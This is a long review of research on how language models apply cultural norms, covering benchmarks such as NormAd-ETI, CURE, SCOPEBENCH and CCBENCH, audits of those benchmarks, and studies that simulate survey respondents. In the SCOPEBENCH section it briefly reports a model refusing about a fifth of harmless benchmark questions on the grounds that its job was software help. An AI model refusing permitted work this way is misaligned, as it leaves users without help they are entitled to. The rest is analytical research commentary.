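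### What the comparison isolates

Because the story doesn't change between levels, a drop in accuracy must come from the change in context. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 37 points when it was given only the country instead of the rule of thumb. It could usually apply a rule it was given, but often failed when it had to supply the rule itself.

The drop doesn't show whether GPT-4 lacked the norms or failed to use them, because NormAd never asks about the same norms directly.

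*NORMCRAFT* comes closer to separating knowledge from use, because one model writes out the relevant norms and another uses them in its reply. A small model's replies to a set of cultural queries reflected the reference norm 52% of the time, and 73% when a somewhat larger model without special training supplied the norms. The small model may have lacked some of those norms, so the improvement doesn't prove that it had been failing to apply knowledge it already had.

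NormAd-ETI also tests adaptation less directly than Sarah's story suggests. Each story has one label, so a model never has to disapprove of Michael's behavior in Egypt and then approve of it somewhere else. A model that applies the same manners everywhere can score fairly well if those manners are common enough, as the results without context show. A stricter test would run the same story with several countries, each with its own correct answer.

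### What the stories leave out

All the stories are in English. Rao and colleagues argue that models use their knowledge more effectively in English, and that testing in other languages would introduce differences in language skill. But the characters in the published examples have names like Michael, Tom, Emily and Zoe. These names may pull a model toward the norms of English-speaking countries even when the prompt specifies Egypt.

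The labels also allow for no variation within a country, so they cannot represent an Egyptian host who would be delighted by an empty plate. The survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* handles this better. Its 25,422 respondents rated the appropriateness of scenarios on a six-point scale, so it can record that a society finds something mildly rude. One weakness of the survey is that, on average, 70% of the respondents in each society were students.

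Rao and colleagues don't intend their labels as standards that models should impose on people. They would prefer users to state their own norms, or to opt out of some kinds of adaptation, and they warn that a model that adapts too readily may seem to be manipulating people by mimicking them. The rule-of-thumb level is relevant to this preference because it resembles a conversation in which the user has explained how things are done in their family.

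Even then, the model only gives a verdict. If a user asked how to be a good guest next week, the model would have to bring up the plate on its own, and NormAd doesn't measure whether it would.

### CURE: verdicts with explanations

A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might judge Michael's behavior unacceptable on the grounds that finishing everything is greedy, and it would get the same credit as a model that based its verdict on the real reason Egyptian guests leave some food. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) therefore ask for an explanation as well as a verdict. They call a test with verdicts alone "thin" and one with explanations "thick". The terms come from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who distinguished between recording what people do and interpreting what it means to them.

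Vo and Koyejo gave ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3, 1,000 stories from NormAd. In the thick version, the prompt named the country and asked for a verdict, then two to four sentences identifying the relevant norm. GPT-5 judged each explanation by comparing it with the reference norm. Its instructions required the explanation to include the same action, get right whether the norm is for or against it, and keep any conditions. The resulting score, which they call Coverage, ranged from 0.40 to 0.55, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring highest.

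These scores may be too low, because an explanation can be correct about the country and still cite a different norm from the one in the answer key. In addition, about three in ten stories are Neutral, and their rules don't bear on the story. If the judge used those rules as the reference, no sensible explanation could match them. Vo and Koyejo don't report Coverage separately for each label, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. Explanations are also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its verdict. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave plausible justifications for biased answers.

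Models also gave more accurate verdicts on NormAd when they had to explain them. The reason isn't obvious, because the prompt asked for the verdict first, so the models had no written reasoning to draw on when they gave it. The result fits poorly with Vo and Koyejo's conclusion that thin tests systematically overestimate cultural competence, because on NormAd the thin test gave the lower accuracy. The Coverage scores do support the narrower claim that a model can often judge an action correctly without being able to state the norm behind the judgement.

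To check GPT-5's ratings as a judge, three people rated 400 responses from NormAd and the three other datasets in CURE. GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.72 and 0.81, but differed strongly on 78 responses. Many of these disagreements were about distinctions between subgroups within a country.

Vo and Koyejo built their own dataset, SpecNorm, about such subgroups. Its 3,766 scenarios cover 145 countries and describe people by details such as ethnicity, religion or region, which NormAd leaves out. The judge accepted an explanation only if it gave the subgroup's own norm, not just a general one for the country. No model scored above 0.58.

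## Knowing when a cultural norm applies

Before a model can apply a norm, it has to determine whether the norm is relevant to the situation. The Egyptian rule about leaving food on the plate applies to what Michael did at Tom's dinner party, but it would be irrelevant to a story about how he greeted the other guests. Singh and colleagues call this relevance applicability and distinguish it from conformity, which is whether an action follows a norm that applies.

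In NormAd-ETI, the model makes both decisions with one answer. Yes and No imply that the rule applies, and Neither is supposed to mean that it doesn't. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues published an audit that measures the two decisions separately to check the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is named after.

### A label that depends on a missing rule

In one of the Neutral stories, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule attached to the story is about dressing neatly and not wearing old clothes. If the prompt includes the rule, a careful reader will see that it is unrelated to what Maria did and answer Neither. If the prompt gives only the country, Peru, the reader can't know that the label depends on a rule about clothes. Thanking one's host is presumably good manners in Peru, so Yes is a sensible answer,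 but it counts as wrong.

Even the country in the prompt is arbitrary. Maria's story comes from the material on Austria, and Peru is there only to create the mismatch. Likewise, for all 797 Neutral stories in the corrected data, the prompt never names the country the story was written for.

Singh and colleagues tested five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and two frontier models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini's accuracy was 92.8% with the rule of thumb, 71.5% with the value and country, and 65.3% with the country alone. The averages for all seven models were 78.4%, 61.2% and 54.6%, respectively.

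The last of Gemini's scores is low mainly because it missed the Neutral stories, rather than because it knows little about etiquette. Given only the country, it judged about 94% of the other stories correctly but none of the Neutral ones. About three in ten stories are Neutral, so a model that never answered Neither would score only 69.5% even if it judged every other story correctly, and Gemini came close to that.

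Gemini was less accurate when given only the country than when given the rule, and neutral stories account for more than 90% of that drop. Across the seven models, they account for a little over half of the average drop. Most of the rest comes from stories in which a character breaks a norm. The models recognized 92% of these violations when given the rule, but only 66% when given just the country.

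### Two questions instead of one

Singh and colleagues wrote two new prompts, called probes, to separate the decisions. In the applicability probe, the model answers only whether the rule (or the country's norms, if the prompt gives no rule) is relevant to the character's action. They removed the question at the end of each story about whether the action was acceptable, so that it wouldn't influence the model's answer. In the conformity probe, the model must answer Yes or No, and it is scored only on the 1,818 stories with a relevant rule.

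They scored both probes with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the conformity probe, sensitivity is the share of acceptable actions that the model accepts, and specificity is the share of violations that it rejects. J is their sum minus 1. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 97.0% of the acceptable actions and rejected 59.8% of the violations, so its J was 0.970 + 0.598 − 1 = 0.568. A perfect model would score 1. A model that always answers Yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as for random guessing.

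Plain accuracy would be misleading because a model could get 69.5% right in the applicability probe by answering "it applies" every time. A model that is strict about everything also gets a low J. When given only the country, the smallest model, Ministral-3B, rejected nearly all the violations but also 90% of the acceptable actions, which gave it a J of 0.098.

| J on each probe | Rule of thumb | Value plus country | Country alone |
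|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.807 | 0.513 | 0.150 |
| Applicability: GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.808 | 0.381 | 0.110 |
| Applicability: mean of seven models | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.878 |
| Conformity: GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.964 | 0.719 | 0.568 |
| Conformity: mean of seven models | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

The figure of 0.045 doesn't show that models can't distinguish relevant norms from irrelevant ones. Peru surely has norms about greeting a host, so the answer that they bear on Maria's behaviour is right in any ordinary sense, and conflicts only with a label based on a rule the model hasn't seen. A perfectly informed Peruvian would have the same problem. The scores with the rule of thumb are a much fairer measure of applicability. With it, the two frontier models correctly classified an irrelevant rule about five times in six,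 and seldom marked a relevant one as irrelevant.

The conformity scores are easier to interpret, because a country's norms determine whether an action breaks one of them. The drop in these scores reflects knowledge that a model lacked or didn't use, and the two frontier models differ widely. In 22 stories about unsuitable gifts in Latin America, Luna approved of 19 gifts when told only the country, while Gemini approved of one.

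Some of the errors on Neutral stories come from the wording of the original question. Singh and colleagues tried adding a sentence that defines Neither as "the rule does not apply". With the rule in the prompt, the models got 80% of the Neutral stories right on average, up from 47%, but did worse on the Yes and No stories because they answered Neither too often. Defining all three options worked better. Accuracy on Neutral stories rose to 73% without falling on the Yes and No stories, and overall accuracy rose from 78% to about 87%. When the prompt gave only the country, no wording solved the problem, as one would expect if the necessary information is missing.

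### Small models treat a broken rule as an irrelevant one

A rule about leaving food on the plate applies to a guest who empties his plate as much as to one who doesn't. A model that correctly judges whether a rule applies should therefore answer "does not apply" as often for stories where a character follows the rule as for stories where a character breaks it. Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the conflation gap.

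When the prompt included the rule, the gap was less than one percentage point for both frontier models. For the five small models, it averaged 38 points, and for three of them it was between 55 and 60. When a character broke a rule, these three often answered that the rule was irrelevant to the action. The other two, both Qwen models, had gaps of 6 and 11 points.

Having the model write a short rationale before answering narrowed the gap. For Gemma-4B, one of the three models with a large gap, it fell from 56 points to 15. But Luna had almost no gap even without a rationale, so a lack of written reasoning can't fully explain the gap. Singh and colleagues suspect that small models don't represent the two ideas separately. They call this suggestive because they tested only two frontier models, which differ from the small ones in training as well as size.

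### What remains of the original conclusions

Rao and colleagues concluded that models do worse when the prompt gives less cultural context. All seven models in the audit did, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how badly they adapt, because much of it comes from stories that the prompt makes unanswerable. Without those stories, little of Gemini's drop remains.

Their finding that models recognize acceptable behaviour better than violations also still holds, at least when the prompt gives only the country. Luna, for example, accepted 40% of violations. Their finding about gifts holds too, since gifts were the hardest of the four categories at every level of context.

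The regional pattern is weaker. When given only the country, and with the three labels weighted equally, the seven models averaged 55% on stories from English-speaking countries and 50% on stories from the African-Islamic cluster, with overlapping confidence intervals. The models did best on the Confucian cluster, averaging 58%.

Rao and colleagues also attributed the errors on Neutral stories to overconfidence. This explanation no longer works when the prompt gives only the country. It may be partly right when the prompt includes the rule, because even frontier models failed to recognize that some rules were irrelevant after Singh and colleagues had defined the Neither option. Still, it seems reasonable to tell a model what the options mean before concluding that it is overconfident.

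These distinctions matter because other researchers reuse the stories. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 of them, giving only the country as context, to score 18 models on their understanding of cultural norms. Li and colleagues first removed ambiguous stories, then those that all three baseline models had solved. Models almost never solve Neutral stories in this format, so the second step probably raised their share. The 18 models averaged about 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. Li and colleagues contrast this modest gain with larger gains on other abilities, such as working out what somebody else believes. Without results for each label, it's hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from unanswerable stories.

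### Norms for some people and norms for everyone

Whether a norm applies also depends on who is acting. A ban on torture applies to everyone, but the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice doesn't. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could tell these kinds of norm apart. Its dataset contains 975 universal norms, mostly from safety and ethics datasets and human-rights treaties, and 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries, from surveys of residents and existing collections. Three annotators reviewed each candidate norm, and the researchers discarded about a quarter because fewer than two annotators agreed with the proposed label.

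Some researchers distinguish three kinds of error in judging when a cultural norm applies. Inflation is treating a local custom as binding on everyone. Deflation is treating a universal norm as a local custom. Displacement is assigning a custom to the wrong country.

When the models only had to label each norm as universal or specific, inflation was rare, at most 7.6%. Deflation ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. Two human annotators labelled a sample of 100 norms, and 94% of their agreed answers were correct, so most of the models' errors don't seem to come from categories that are too vague to apply.

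The pattern reversed when the models had to say, for one country at a time, whether a norm was specifically tied to its culture. Deflation almost disappeared, and inflation reached 33% for Llama 4 Maverick. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden tendency to overgeneralize, but they count an answer as inflation whenever the model links a norm to any country other than its source, even just one. Customs are often shared across borders. People in Japan, as in China, avoid standing chopsticks upright because it recalls a funeral, so a model that knows this would count as inflating a Chinese norm. The measure also favors models that tend to answer No. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest inflation rate, 3%, but it denied the norm's connection with its own source country 78% of the time. A statistic like Youden's J, which accounts for both kinds of error, would have shown this.

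In the last task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each containing one of the three errors, and the models had to judge whether each statement was culturally accurate. GPT-5.5 then marked the answers, labelling an answer "harmful" if the model accepted the error or gave further wrong information. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 29% for o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused about a fifth of the questions on the grounds that its job was to help with software. When Liang and colleagues had models from two other companies mark a sample of the answers, no model's rate of harmful answers changed by more than 6 percentage points.

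Models accepted or compounded inflation in only 2% to 17% of cases, but deflation in 44% to 87%. Some of these deflation errors may be mild. GPT-5.5 was instructed to present a universal norm as if it "originates from or is unique to" one culture, and a statement that people in some country condemn cruelty to prisoners is true even though people elsewhere condemn it too. The low rate for inflation is more informative, and it's good news that models seldom agree that a local custom is a duty for everyone.

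Across the 21 models, skill at labelling norms barely correlated with how they handled the false statements (0.09). The six best at labelling, all with at least 97% accuracy, gave harmful answers to 40–42% of the statements. This resembles the gap between knowing a norm and using it, but the doubtful deflation statements make the evidence weaker than it looks.

### Guessing a culture from a name

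A model can also apply a norm to a user who never mentioned a culture. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024), all seven models tested gave significantly different answers to users from different cultural backgrounds. GPT-4's answers differed most, though by a small margin. These are old models, and the result doesn't show whether users would have welcomed the differences.

A name is a particularly risky cue because it may reflect a marriage, a grandparent's origins or the parents' taste. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studies how names shape models' answers. A result for one cue, such as a name, may not hold for another, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates.

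Models also differ in what they associate with a name. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of a Dutch street language, compares how models and human participants rated the likely ethnic background, gender, age and social class of people with 80 different names. Agreement was generally highest for gender. GEITje-7B-ultra hardly distinguished between the names by ethnicity, and the few associations it made tended to be the reverse of people's (a correlation of −0.71). Such a model could easily pick the wrong culture if it adapted its advice to the user's name, though the ratings alone don't show that models do this.

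A wrong guess matters more on some topics than others. A user who gets a temperature in the wrong unit can convert it. But if a woman with an Afghan name asks about contraception, and the model wrongly assumes that she would rather not discuss it directly and that her elders should decide, she may get worse medical advice.

### How far a model should adapt

Rao and colleagues argue that without cultural adaptation, models serve some users worse than others and may alienate them. They cite studies suggesting that systems designed for particular groups, such as Black Americans, can increase users' trust and comfort. Besides the risk of mimicry, they warn that highly adaptable models could reinforce polarized views between groups with a history of conflict. They leave open how far adaptation should go.

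*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier NormAd, penalizes both too little adaptation and too much. The researchers object to tests that treat a user as simply belonging to a culture or not, because a model that assumes everyone from a given background follows its traditions will stereotype people. The benchmark uses 60 personas from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Each persona accepts some of its culture's values and rejects others, which determines the norms it follows or avoids. The model sees 18 earlier conversations that reveal these preferences without stating where the person is from, then answers a health question.

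Given these conversations, GPT-5.2 met 52% of the personas' preferences for avoiding a norm, but only 6.5% of their preferences for following one. Varadarajan and colleagues call the first figure "stereotype resistance", but that name overstates the result, because GPT-5.2 still scored 47% on avoiding norms, and 3.5% on following them, with no information about the user. It mostly gave the answer it would have given anyone, which happened to suit people who had given up their culture's traditions. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a Western default.

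Even when the prompt listed the persona's norms, GPT-5.2 met only 22% of the preferences for following a norm. The scoring may partly explain this. The checklist for each answer contained about 7 to 16 recommendations on average, depending on the culture, and a doctor who tried to accommodate that many norms in one reply about a rash would sound very strange. The LLM judge also agreed with each of two human annotators on only 62–64% of answers, while the annotators agreed with each other on 74%. The low scores therefore don't show that most of the advice was bad, but they show little sign of excessive adaptation.

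Adaptation can also be superficial, as when a model adds cultural details that a user never asked for but misses what matters to them. In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Indian participants wrote essays with help from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, an Indian model. The researchers found that both models made writing more uniform and presented Indian culture as exotic. Prompting could add more Indian foods, festivals and other cultural references, but it did not remove the deeper biases.

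Rao and colleagues propose avoiding much of this by letting users specify their own norms and values. They suggest it for a future version of NormAd and haven't tested whether people would do it or like the results. But the audit offers some support, because models do best when the prompt states the rule. The two frontier models could then usually tell whether the rule applied and whether somebody had broken it. The weaker small models could not reliably tell whether the rule applied, so if a user explained a family custom to one of them, it might dismiss the custom as irrelevant.

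A model shouldn't always follow a norm that a user states, since the norm may harm other people. Liang and colleagues hold that certain protections apply regardless of local custom, though they concede that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute this. The models in their test also accepted or compounded the error in 41% to 71% of the statements that assigned a custom to the wrong country. A model that defers to users therefore has to distinguish "in my family, we finish everything on the plate" from "people in Egypt finish everything on the plate", because the user is the authority on their own family but may be wrong about Egypt.

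The proposal also relies on users to supply a lot of information, but Varadarajan and colleagues point out that people seldom declare their background or beliefs in conversation. A visitor preparing for dinner in Cairo can't supply the rule about the plate, because that is what they need the model to tell them. The name of the country is enough reason to bring up local customs with a visitor, though somebody who lives there may only want help with the seating plan.

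## Simulated people compared with survey answers

Each story in NormAd has one correct verdict, even where people in the country would disagree. Surveys record such disagreements, so many researchers compare models with survey answers instead. These researchers give the model the name of a country or a description of a person, ask it a survey question, and check how closely its answers match those of real respondents.

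The prompts vary a good deal. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses one prompt that requests the values "widely shared" in a culture and another that tells the model to simulate a single respondent with a given demographic profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) covers 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Its questions refer only to "your country", so the model has to get the country from the persona.

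Researchers also collect the model's answers in different ways. Some read the probability the model gives to each option. Others repeat the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model what share of people would choose each option. Researchers can also simulate one real respondent at a time and check whether the model gives that person's answer.

### Naming a country

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability that an early Anthropic model gave each answer with the share of respondents in each country who chose it.

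Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. To get the distance between a model's shares and a country's shares, one first averages the two, option by option. If p is the model's share for an option, q the country's share and m their average, then

distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model and the people never choose the same option. If a country splits evenly between two options and the model always picks one of them, the similarity is 0.44. The score ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "strongly disagree" are equally far from "strongly agree".

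When the prompt didn't mention a country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Adding the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" for each of six countries made the answers most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions instead did not have this effect.

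Adaptation looks much less successful on individual questions. One asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and about 31% of both Russians and Americans said it was morally unacceptable. Without a cue, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and mostly chose "depends on the situation". When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, taking the model from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. In its written explanation, the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

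Durmus and colleagues tested a single model and warn that surveys written for people have limited construct validity when models take them. Researchers still use the dataset to test newer models. In *Wrong Together* (2026), for example, six newer models answer its questions as a randomly sampled person from a given country.

### Matched people from Egypt and the United States

A comparison with national shares can't show whether a model distinguishes between people in the same country. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore simulated individual respondents to the World Values Survey in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). They matched each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education level and marital status. Each persona combined these traits with the region where the person lived, and there were 303 personas per country.

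The models answered 30 survey questions as each persona, in English and in Arabic. The researchers wrote four versions of every question to reduce the influence of wording. They asked each version five times and kept the most common answer.

They scored the answers in two ways. The hard metric gives 1 if the model chose the same option as the real respondent, and 0 otherwise. The soft metric gives partial credit when the options have an order:

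soft score = 1 − |model's option − respondent's option| / (number of options − 1)

Suppose the question is how important religion is in the respondent's life, with four options from "very important" (1) to "not at all important" (4). If the respondent chose 1 and the model chose 2, the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the options have no order, or the respondent answered "don't know", the soft score is the same as the hard score. The researchers left out questions that the matched Egyptian and American had answered the same way, so that a model couldn't earn points for views the two shared.

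Averaged over four models, including GPT-3.5, the soft score was 47 out of 100 for Egypt and 59 for the United States. The hard scores were 27 and 34. Random guessing earns a soft score of 58 on a question with four ordered options if the real answers are evenly spread, so a soft score near 50 doesn't mean that the models got half of the answers right. Some questions had unordered options, so 58 isn't the right baseline for the whole test. The difference between the countries is more informative than either score. The personas were matched, so the higher scores for the United States can't be due simply to the Americans in the sample being older or better educated.

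The fit also varied within the countries. It improved with social class and education, and was better for men than women and for older people than younger ones. Newer models show part of this pattern in their default values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Without a persona to follow, the models answered most like people who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries. A persona prompt therefore has to shift the answers further for a poor respondent than for a rich one.

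AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to improve the fit with anthropological prompting, which tells the model to reason about the persona as an anthropologist would before it answers. The model considers how insiders and outsiders see the culture, and the person's economic background, values and experiences. With GPT-3.5 and English questions, the soft score for Egypt rose from 0.483 to 0.510 and the hard score from 0.244 to 0.284. Scores also became more equal across social classes and education levels. These gains are small, and some may come simply from having the model reason before it answers, which the ordinary persona prompt did not require.

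The method has had mixed results in other tests. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for two small open models and reports F1, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On tasks such as finding offensive posts, the average score improved in four of five languages. The score for detecting offensive language in Arabic rose from 39 to 76, but the score for detecting gender bias in Chinese fell from 17 to 0. On the hard version of CulturalBench, the prompt lowered the score for four of five countries, including Turkey, where it fell from 48 to 28.

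### Personality in everyday scenarios

Survey questions are abstract, and a model may respond differently to a concrete situation. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, June 2025) presents *CulturalPersonas*, a test with 3,000 scenario questions about life in Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. In one Brazilian scenario, a player misses a crucial shot in a local football game and has to win back the team's trust. The options range from openly admitting the mistake to avoiding eye contact and shifting the blame. Each question measures one of the "Big Five" personality traits, in this case agreeableness. The other four are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism.

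GPT-4o wrote the scenarios from academic articles about each country, and two students who had grown up there checked the norms and a sample of the questions. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B to answer as someone born and raised in the country, and named two of its norms in the prompt. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare the resulting trait scores with those of real people. This distance measures how far the scores would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

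With multiple-choice answers, the distance was 12% to 34% smaller than with five existing personality tests, depending on the country and the test. When models wrote their own answers, the distance was only 4% to 17% smaller than with the two tests that allow this. Removing the country and the norms from the prompt increased the average distance for Brazil by 31%. The researchers removed both together, so this doesn't show whether the word "Brazil" alone would have been enough.

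The comparison has a more basic weakness because the real people never answered the scenario questions. Their scores come from a standard questionnaire with 120 statements about the respondent. A smaller distance may mean that the scenarios bring out a more Brazilian personality in the model, or only that their answer options happen to produce a spread of scores closer to the human one. The human samples also differ greatly in size, with 212,625 people from the United States and 98 from Saudi Arabia.

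### What newer models get right

The newest models estimate national values far more accurately than those of 2023. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash with the ten survey indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models estimated what share of a population would choose each option, and the researchers placed the results on the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from those of the 40 countries studied. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 units for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

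The error still varied widely by country, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors, which fits with GPT-5's failure to move toward Japan in *The American Ghost in the Machine*.

The models were also out of date. When the prompt gave no year, their portrayal of a country best matched, on average, a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't help. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change. Values in six other countries had reversed direction at some point, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

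*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of topics, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey across 13 countries and seven languages, with one language per country. Naming the country helped most with religion, and all four models tested did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not reproduce the high level of trust in China. Naming the country also helped more for countries such as Jordan and Egypt than for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' default answers needed only small and selective changes.

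A good match may partly reflect memorization. Wightman and colleagues point out that models have probably been trained on both the questions and the published results of the World Values Survey. This isn't necessarily a problem for a test of cultural knowledge, since memorized answers from Jordanians are still information about Jordan. But a model that relies on memorized answers might do worse on questions that haven't appeared in any survey.

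### Answers that change with the format

If a model's answers depend on trivial details of the prompt, it makes little sense to say that they match one country better than another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about whose values a model's answers reflect.

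Khan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues could make the models answer like people from 15 countries. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people from different countries. With a prompt that software optimized for the task, the ratio was still 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a country's views better than a model does.

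This comparison is probably too harsh on the models. GlobalOpinionQA contains only national results, so the human answers are presumably averages, which tend to lie near the middle of the scale. A model that picks one option per question will often be far from the average, as would a real Egyptian. It would be fairer to average the answers of many simulated Egyptians before comparing them with the survey.

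The instability is harder to dismiss, though researchers can reduce it. AlKhamissi and colleagues used several wordings of each question. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages, and cite earlier work in which percentages from different prompts correlated above 0.96. Khan and colleagues don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers commit to a design before they see the results.

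The wording of the persona also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five open models and found that an interview format and the use of names can reduce stereotyping and improve the match. If a model stereotypes Egyptians, for example, the prompt may be the cause.

### Whether the cultural cue does the work

Almost any addition to a prompt can change a model's answer, so a change after a country cue doesn't prove that the model has adapted to the culture. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, compare this problem to the placebo effect in medicine. They added either culturally relevant details to prompts or irrelevant ones, such as a house number or a favourite programming language. The models then answered questions where culture should matter, such as those on etiquette, and questions where it mostly shouldn't, such as exam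 questions. Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-4, varied significantly in their answers with both kinds of detail and on both kinds of question.

The objection is strong against any study that only reports how much the answers changed. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) partly answers it by showing that GPT-4o and Claude changed their ratings more systematically in response to demographic details than to irrelevant ones, although some of the changes after irrelevant details were larger.

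A better reply is to check the direction of the change. A house number may change an answer about religion, but there is no reason it should bring the answer closer to what Jordanians think. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, naming a country moved the models by 0.39 to 0.55 units on the map and reduced their error by 0.32 to 0.38. Most of the movement was therefore in the right direction, which a placebo effect can't explain.

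*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) uses another control, giving each simulated respondent to the European Social Survey a wrong country and leaving the rest of the persona unchanged. This tests whether the model responds to the particular country or merely to the presence of a country name. The researchers conclude that the simulated people reflect assumptions about countries more than the attitudes of individuals.

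### The missing disagreement

Even when a model gets a country's average right, the people it simulates tend to be too similar. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this with World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real people do. The ratio was 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini. Only a Llama model without post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, had a ratio above 1.

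Some of this loss comes from always taking the model's most likely answer. Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a persona trust strangers. The model will answer "trust" for all of them, and the disagreement will disappear even though each guess was reasonable. Sampling answers from the model's probabilities should restore the disagreement. Ziaei tried this with two models fine-tuned on survey answers, and it hardly helped, so the probabilities themselves were too concentrated. One of the two models had kept 70% to 87% of the spread of human answers in Western countries, but only 11% in Nigeria.

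The personas also did surprisingly little to help the models predict individual answers, even though they included each respondent's religion, trust in others, and a summary of their values (for example, "strongly traditional"), as well as age and country. The best model without survey training, GPT-4o, predicted 52.8% of the answers correctly. Predicting each question's most common answer for every respondent, regardless of country, would have scored 52.6%.

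*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes a correction that spreads out the simulated answers without changing their average, and reports a better match with the human distribution. This is useful for simulating a population, but it doesn't help a chatbot identify which of its Egyptian users hold the minority view.

### From a population to one user

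Matching a population's answers shows that a model has cultural knowledge, in this case about values, but not that it adapts to a user. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this difference directly by asking the same questions with three kinds of country cue. The distance between the model's answers and those of people in the country was initially between 0.31 and 0.37, and the table shows how much each cue reduced it.

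| | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when they had to predict what someone else would say, and worst when the user mentioned their home country. GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different answers to users who said where they were from, but these answers were hardly any closer to the views of people in their countries. A test that used only the prediction prompt would have made GPT-5.4 look much more adaptable than it was with users.

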